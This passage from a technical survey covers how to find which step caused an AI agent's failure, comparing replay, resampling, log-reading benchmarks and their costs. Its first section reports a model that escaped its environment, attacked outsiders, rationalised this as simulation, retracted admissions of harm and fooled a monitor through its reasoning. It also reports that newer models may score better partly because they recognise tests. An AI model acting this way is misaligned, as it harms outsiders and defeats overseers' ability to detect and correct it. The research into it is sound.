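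They call this "motivated reasoning". They also counted 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. In the most common kind, a model inferred that the target was simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects also contain such files. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. That conclusion was false, so a model that reaches it more often will give more invalid arguments for it, and the count partly measures how often Mythos 5 gave the wrong answer. The drift within a run is better evidence of motivation because the model and the question stay the same.

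### Why did newer models behave better?

Both organizations also tested models in simulated scenarios that didn't continue a recorded incident. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios, each opening with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a security task. They counted how often a model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider. Anthropic used an automated auditor, a model that built the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, which is a much broader category.

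| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic's scenarios | Last stage of an attack, AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

The rates differ up to a hundredfold for the same model, so we can't use any of them to estimate how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. Mythos 5 did worst in both, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about the reason for the improvement, which could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

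The models' reasoning suggests that test awareness may explain the improvement. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, while the more recent Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore aren't confident that the improvement comes from better alignment. Looking only at newer models' runs that never mention a test wouldn't establish the cause, because a model can recognize a test without writing so, and these runs may also differ from the others in other ways.

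Starting from one half-trained version of Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the released model with a branch that received more exercises in accepting limits and admitting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the branch. This is good evidence that training affects biased reasoning in these tests. But the experiment did not measure the rate of attacks, and the extra exercises might also have taught the model to recognize a test.

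Resampling also can't easily distinguish the two explanations. When Anthropic let other models take over the Mythos 5 run at action 67, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But at the chosen point in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never declined. In each case the newer model was continuing from another model's actions, so its response may be weak evidence of whether it would have reached that point by itself.

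### How far the replays can be trusted

The kept part of the transcript limits what resampling can show. Every continuation of the Mythos 5 run began after the model had left its intended environment, and Anthropic acknowledges that some misbehavior in the continuations may carry on from what came before. Two edits at the same point can still be compared, because both have the same history. But a rate such as 45% describes a model with that history, and the momentum results suggest that this matters a great deal. Scenarios that start afresh avoid the problem but lose the details of the real incident.

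Simulated tools complicate the question of whether the model can tell a real system from a simulated one, because after the cut, a model that calls its surroundings simulated is right. Mythos 5 considered that its tool results might be simulated in 9% of AISI's replays, too few to explain its behavior. In 89% of the separate scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis of the incident. The simulation can skew results in either direction, since a model that notices it may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects a test of its alignment may hold back.

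The graders also make mistakes, and Anthropic could not check all of their output by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. Its results at action 67 illustrate the problem with absolute rates. Mythos 5 took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of the five-turn continuations, but in the test with other models it went ahead in about 77% of single turns. Five turns should give more opportunities than one, so the two graders must have been counting different things.

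A grader can still bias comparisons between conditions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the reasoning's claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor. A grader with the same weakness would be more lenient in whichever condition led the model to make more such claims. Showing the grader only the actions and tool results is a safer way to measure actions.

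Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or interpretability, because it says researchers have the most experience with them. That experience didn't prevent the misreading in July, which came from taking the written reasoning too literally. Follow-up answers can also mislead, because they depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. When it acknowledged possible harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

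Resampling seems the better guide to the narrower question of what would have changed the model's actions, because it records what the model does after the change. It doesn't show what the model believed, though interpretability tools might eventually help with that. One such tool, which translates a model's internal activity into text, produced text suggesting the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called it simulated. But the tool can invent content, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

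## How accurate are these methods, and what do they cost?

Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a real agent's behavior, so they need another way to check an attribution method's answers. They can plant a cause and see whether the method finds it, compare its answer with the step that people label as the mistake, or compare its answer with results from replaying the run many more times than the method did. The right answer is defined differently in each test, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

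### Finding the mistake from the log

Who&When is a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with human labels for the decisive error in each. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines that error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts read the logs to find it, spending about 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first labels. Language models that read the same logs correctly named the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%.

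Newer methods do much better. Most still only read the log, but they reorganize it before a language model makes the final choice. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces which steps relied on earlier ones, to avoid blaming a step that only repeats an earlier mistake. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to build a graph of these dependencies and another to search it while checking the original log. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network called DuoTrace on successful runs. DuoTrace passes only the most unusual 20% of steps, with their neighbors, to a judge. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits long logs into segments and shows the model one segment in full beside summaries of the others.

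| Method | Exact step, 126 runs by automatically built teams | Exact step, 58 runs by a hand-built team | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% | about 39% |
| FALAT, best model for each set | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% | about 47% |
| DuoTrace with a judge called CORRECT | 58.7% | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| DeFA, best model | – | – | 52.7% |

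*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reported gains of 36.59% on the first set and 13.51% on the second over the strongest baseline on each. These gains are relative, so a 13.51% gain would raise a score of 29% to only about 33%.

Small differences between these scores mean little. On the hand-built team's 58 runs, getting 18 answers right instead of 17 raises the score from 29.3% to 31.0%. Results also depend on who runs the test. With the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, an earlier method called CHIEF scores 29.3% on these runs in Bakish and colleagues' table but 10.3% in a rerun by Rafi and colleagues. Always naming the last step scores 12.1% on these runs, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). That is slightly more than the best method scored on them in 2025 (8.8%).

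In the DuoTrace comparison, FAMAS scores highest on those 58 runs, at 41.4%. It reruns the failed task repeatedly and looks for actions associated with failure. It scores only 23.8% on the other 126 runs, so rerunning the task doesn't help everywhere.

Errors are even harder to locate in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,140 failures labeled by people. The decisive error came a median of 48 recorded steps before the end of the run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of these failures, and a new method designed for long runs found it in 24.1%.

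*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds replay to the judging. It picks a suspect step, replays the run with a patch for the suspected error, and revises its answer based on whether the outcome changed. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judge model, with the largest gains on structured tool use.

### A mistake and a cause can be different steps

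The Who&When definition sounds causal, but nobody reran the agents to make the labels. It also assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right, but a real agent may make another mistake. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time after someone corrects an early error. The error is still decisive under the definition, but there is a 34% chance that three reruns would all fail, and an investigator might then conclude that the correction had no effect.

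In the refund run, a person reading the log would probably label the decision as the mistake, because the search query looks reasonable and the agent relied on a policy without checking its date. In replay, however, the query raised the chance of a refund by 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the decision. A method that attributes the refund mainly to the query would therefore be counted as wrong if scored against the label, but correct if scored against replay. The label is more useful for teaching the agent to check dates, while the replayed effect is more useful for predicting how many refunds a change would prevent.

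*FALAT* and *SIRCA* also assess whether correcting a step would fix the outcome, but they rely on a language model's judgment instead of a rerun. Their scores measure agreement with human readers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such judgments can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In a collection of attacks on agents that they use as an example, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from outside services. This doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of all the test cases used it.

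### Planted errors

Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, replaces human judgment with planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's builders insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. This has produced 12,326 failures with a known error. In a sample of 300, DeFA found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of cases, and a single plain prompt to the same model found it in 69.7%. On the original Who&When, DeFA scored 52.7% and the single prompt scored 17.9%.

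Planted errors are evidently much easier to find than the errors people label, so the 80.3% is weak evidence about natural failures. Planted errors may be easier to find partly because of where they occur. In *RecordRoute* (2026), always naming the last step was correct for 49.38% of Who&When Pro cases. An agent has more chances to recover from an early error, and the builders discard runs that recover, so the remaining errors probably tend to come late.

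A failure after the insertion doesn't prove that the inserted error caused it, either. If an agent fails 20% of the time anyway, one in five harmless insertions would pass the same filter. Artificial systems with known equations, such as the two Shah used to test Causal Agent Replay, avoid this problem but are far simpler than real agents.

### Checking replay against more replay

For a natural failure, the best available standard is usually replay itself. A measurement made by replay should at least agree with a second, independent one. Haiyue Zhang tested this in ALFWorld, the text-based simulation of household tasks, using 43 recorded runs by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. At four turns in each run, 172 in all, the model either repeated its original action or took one of four alternatives, then continued to the end. Each of these five options got 16 continuations in each of two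 separately seeded banks:

$$43 \times 4 \times 5 \times 16 \times 2 = 27{,}520 \text{ continuations}.$$

If $p_t(a)$ is the success rate after action $a$ at turn $t$, the effect of the original action $a_t$ compared with the alternatives $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,4}$ is

$$A_t = p_t(a_t) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_t(a_{t,k}).$$

Each bank gives one estimate of each of the 172 effects. Zhang compared the two estimates using increasing numbers of continuations from the first bank and all 16 from the second each time.

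| Continuations per action, first bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Using more continuations raised the Pearson correlation substantially but barely changed the Spearman correlation, probably because a few large effects dominate the former, while most effects are close to zero and noise determines how they rank. Only 3 of the 172 effects had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The median interval was 0.589 wide, so an effect typically had to be at least about 0.3 in magnitude for its interval to exclude zero.

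The pooled ranking mixes turns from different runs, but an investigator usually compares steps within one run, where the banks agreed better. Of the 150 pairs of turns without a tie, they put 103 (69%) in the same order. If the two banks' errors are independent and equally common, each bank ordered at most about 80% of those pairs correctly. Another 108 pairs were tied in at least one bank. Sixteen continuations per action can identify a step with a very large effect, but they can't reliably rank the others.

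Zhang also compared the replays with two scores that take less compute. A language-model judge rated each step −1, 0 or 1, and a hindsight score used the probability of the action given how the run ended. Against an earlier set of replays with three continuations per action, the judge's median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.114, which is weak but statistically significant. The hindsight score's median was 0.019, which is compatible with no association. Against replays with 16 continuations per action, the judge's median rose to 0.775, but Zhang could compute the correlation for only 13 of the 43 runs, and the median's confidence interval extended down to zero.

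### Does a good repair show that the method found the right step?

The audit also tested whether scores help to rescue failed runs. For each of 30 failures, it used a score to pick one of the four turns and the first bank to find which alternative action had succeeded most often there. It used the second bank to measure how well that choice worked, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

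When Zhang chose the turn where the model had been least confident, the new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action from the same turn. The confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 20.6 points, so changing the action probably helped. The hindsight score gave the same result, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two scores identified the same turn in 23 of the 30 failures.

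Choosing the turn by score may have given a useful advantage or none at all. When Zhang picked turns at random and applied the same rule for choosing an action, success was only 3.33 points lower, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The 8.54-point gain alone therefore doesn't show that scoring helped find the right turn, since most of the gain might come from trying several actions and keeping the best.

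A second test also did not clearly confirm part of the repair result. In the first test, choosing the action by its record of successes gave a 7.5-point advantage over taking the first alternative on the list. When Zhang then used the score to choose among 1,324 turns and drew fresh continuations, the advantage fell to 0.83 points, with an interval that included zero. A short training experiment with the hindsight information was also inconclusive.

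Other reports of successful repairs need a similar comparison. On programming problems, the single-step corrections of Bonagiri and colleagues fixed 41.2% of failures, while Self-Refine, an existing method that revises the whole answer without locating any step, fixed 80.3%.

### When replays agree and are still wrong

Two sets of replays can share an error that comparing them won't reveal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this with a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and followed a fixed script from there. The restored runs differed from the original continuation for 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 20 of them when it was 20%. Yet five restored copies of the same state always matched one another.

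The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy received the same wrong draws. Saving and restoring that position removed all the differences. Because the script retried failed calls, the final grade never changed, and a check of final outcomes would have missed the problem.

When estimating an average effect, it does little harm if a continuation gets random draws that differ from the original run's. Giving all the continuations the same draws is worse, because a hundred such continuations contain less information than a hundred independent ones, and the usual formula would overstate the result's precision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing restored runs with an unedited original and reporting how often they agree. None of the replay methods they reviewed, including REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, reports this rate.

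### Predicting an effect instead of measuring it

A trained model that predicts the result of a replay could make most replays unnecessary. In *TRACER*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for a data-analysis agent at a large e-commerce company. A program shortens the agent's tool outputs to save context space, but if it removes something the agent needs, the agent has to call the tool again. The predictor estimates how much later work the agent would avoid if the program kept a particular output in full.

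To check these estimates, Lin and colleagues restored the agent from a snapshot and ran it with the output shortened and with the output in full. They repeated each comparison three times, using the same random seed for both versions. The predicted and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.66, and the predictor got the direction right 84% of the time. It also found 82% of the outputs whose measured effects were among the three largest in a task. Random guessing would find 30 to 60% of them, because a typical task has only five to ten tool outputs.

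These are the most encouraging results so far for replacing replay with prediction, and noise in the three measured comparisons may have lowered the correlation. But the test measured repeated tool calls and tokens, not whether the answer was right. The outdated refund policy would probably get a low score, since the agent read it and paid the refund without extra calls. To find such a document, an investigator would have to train the predictor on refunds, using many runs of similar tasks with known outcomes.

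### How many continuations does one step need?

Suppose an investigator wants to confirm that the query in the refund run raised the chance of a refund from 0.52 to 0.80. Each continuation either ends in a refund or doesn't, so a rate $p$ estimated from $K$ independent continuations has variance $p(1-p)/K$. With $K$ continuations from before the query and $K$ from after it, the standard error of the difference is

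$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.52 \times 0.48}{K}} \approx \frac{0.64}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

This is 0.16 with 16 continuations on each side and 0.064 with 100. The true difference, 0.28, is less than two standard errors with 16 continuations, so a standard test at the 5% level would miss it more than half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the investigator needs about

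$$K \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{\delta^2}$$

continuations on each side. For the query, this is 41. For a difference of 0.05 between rates near 50%, it is almost 1,600, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs.

Testing many steps takes still more continuations, because more steps will look important by chance. If the investigator of a 40-step run sets a stricter threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, testing the query takes about 86 continuations on each side instead of 41. A hundred per step is therefore reasonable for finding effects as large as the query's, but too few for small ones. Sharing noise between the two sides can reduce the number needed.

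### The cost of testing every step

A continuation from step $i$ of an $n$-step run repeats only the remaining $n-i+1$ steps. If the steps are about equally long and continuations are about as long as the original, $K$ continuations from every step cost as much as

$$K \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n-i+1}{n} = \frac{K(n+1)}{2} \approx \frac{Kn}{2}$$

full runs. For 40 steps and $K = 100$, that is about 2,000 runs. The investigator doesn't need a separate control group for each step, because the continuations that start after one step also start just before the next.

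By the same formula, explaining an average reasoning text in *Thought Anchors* would take 7,200 full responses, or about 30 million tokens. Sweeping one of the 64-turn software-engineering runs mentioned earlier would take 3,200 runs and about 420 million tokens.

Caching avoids some of this work. Before a model can continue from step 20, it has to process the text of the earlier steps, but inference software can store the result and reuse it for every continuation that starts with the same text. For a 40-step run of 20,000 tokens with 100 continuations from each step, a model without a cache would process about 40 million tokens of existing text to start the continuations. With a cache, it processes the original 20,000 tokens only once. The continuations add about 40 million new tokens, which the model has to generate with or without a cache, so caching removes at most about half of the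 total. It usually saves less than half of the time, since models process existing text faster than they write new text.

Restoring the tools can also take a long time. The 4,000 restores in this sweep would take almost 16 hours with the older method in the DeltaBox tests, but 8 seconds with DeltaBox.

### Testing fewer steps

The investigator can save more runs by measuring the refund rate at every fourth step, which takes about 550 full runs instead of 2,000, and then testing the steps inside the block where the rate changed most. The second stage takes three more starting points and at most 300 more runs. This works well if one step stands out, but it can miss two important steps in the same block if one raises the refund rate and the other lowers it.

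Another option is to first draw 10 continuations from every step, which takes about as much compute as 200 full runs, and then draw 100 more around the most promising steps. The standard error in the first round is about 0.20 for an effect like the query's, so even large effects can be missed. The final estimate should use only the second-round continuations, for the same reason that Zhang kept the two banks separate.

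A method that uses little compute can also choose which steps to replay, as Ma and colleagues do with log reading. If a filter like DuoTrace kept 8 of 40 steps, replaying only those would take about 400 full runs instead of 2,000.

The filter may discard the step that matters. On the hand-built team's runs in Who&When, the step FALAT chose was within five steps of the human-labeled one at most 53.4% of the time. Replaying that step and the five on either side would therefore still miss the labeled step in nearly half of the failures. *Thought Anchors* showed that attention inside the model is also a weak guide to which steps matter. Replaying a few randomly chosen steps as well is a sensible check, because the filter isn't helping if those steps matter as much as the ones it selected.

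### The methods side by side

In the table, bias is error that remains however many runs the investigator makes, and variance is error due to chance. $K$ is the number of continuations from each starting point, and $n$ is the number of steps.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Bias | Variance | Runs needed | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the recorded transcript | How did earlier text change the probability of the recorded words? | Log and token probabilities; weights for gradients | Omits effects through text the agent would have written instead; gradients add approximation error | None for exact scores; some with random deletions | No new runs; one to a few hundred model passes | Recorded results stay fixed |
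| Language-model judge | Which step looks like the mistake? | Log | Can mistake a symptom for a cause | Low to moderate | No new runs | Judge reads recorded results |
| Score-function estimator | How does the average outcome respond to a small change? | Token probabilities, their gradients and fresh runs | None if the change reaches tools only through sampled text | Very high in long runs | About 630 in the refund case, far more in long runs | Tools run normally and need no derivatives |
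| Straight-through estimator | How does the average outcome respond to a small change? | Weights and a smooth path from the choice to the outcome | Can be large, or hide an effect entirely | Often low, but high at low temperatures | One per estimate | Each tool needs a differentiable stand-in |
| Resampling a sentence | How would the outcome change if the agent wrote something else here? | A model that can continue partial text | Small for plain resampling; filtering on later text adds more | About $0.64/\sqrt{K}$ in the refund case | $K$ per step, about $Kn/2$ for a sweep | Same as replay if a tool call follows |
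| Replaying a changed step | How would the outcome change if this step were different? | The model and a restorable environment | Small with an accurate restore | Same as resampling | $K$ per step, about $Kn/2$ for a sweep; often more for Shapley values | Snapshots, test copies or simulated tools |
| Correcting a step and rerunning | Can a better step here rescue the run? | Same as replay, plus a source of corrections | A correction can add information the agent never had | High with only three reruns | $K$ per correction, plus $K$ plain redraws | Same as replay |
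| Counterfactual with shared noise | Would this particular run have gone differently? | Token probabilities and recorded or inferred noise | Depends on an untestable noise model unless the log has the random state | None with fully recorded noise | One with recorded noise, many with inferred noise | The tools' own randomness must carry over |
| Mediation by transplant | How much of an effect passes through this step? | Control of the input and the step, plus replay | Transplanted text may not fit; selecting runs by outcome distorts the result | Higher, because it combines several rates | 100 to 1,000 for each of four pairings | Results move with the step, or a snapshot supplies them |
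| Activation patching | Does this internal state affect the next choice? | Weights and activations | The patched state may be unnatural; one choice may not predict the whole run | None for a single forward pass | Two or three passes, or $K$ continuations for the final outcome | Needed only if the run continues |
| Learned predictor | What would a replay probably show? | Many past runs with known outcomes | Unreliable on unfamiliar tasks or outcomes | Low for each prediction | Many for training, then none | Predictor learns from past results |
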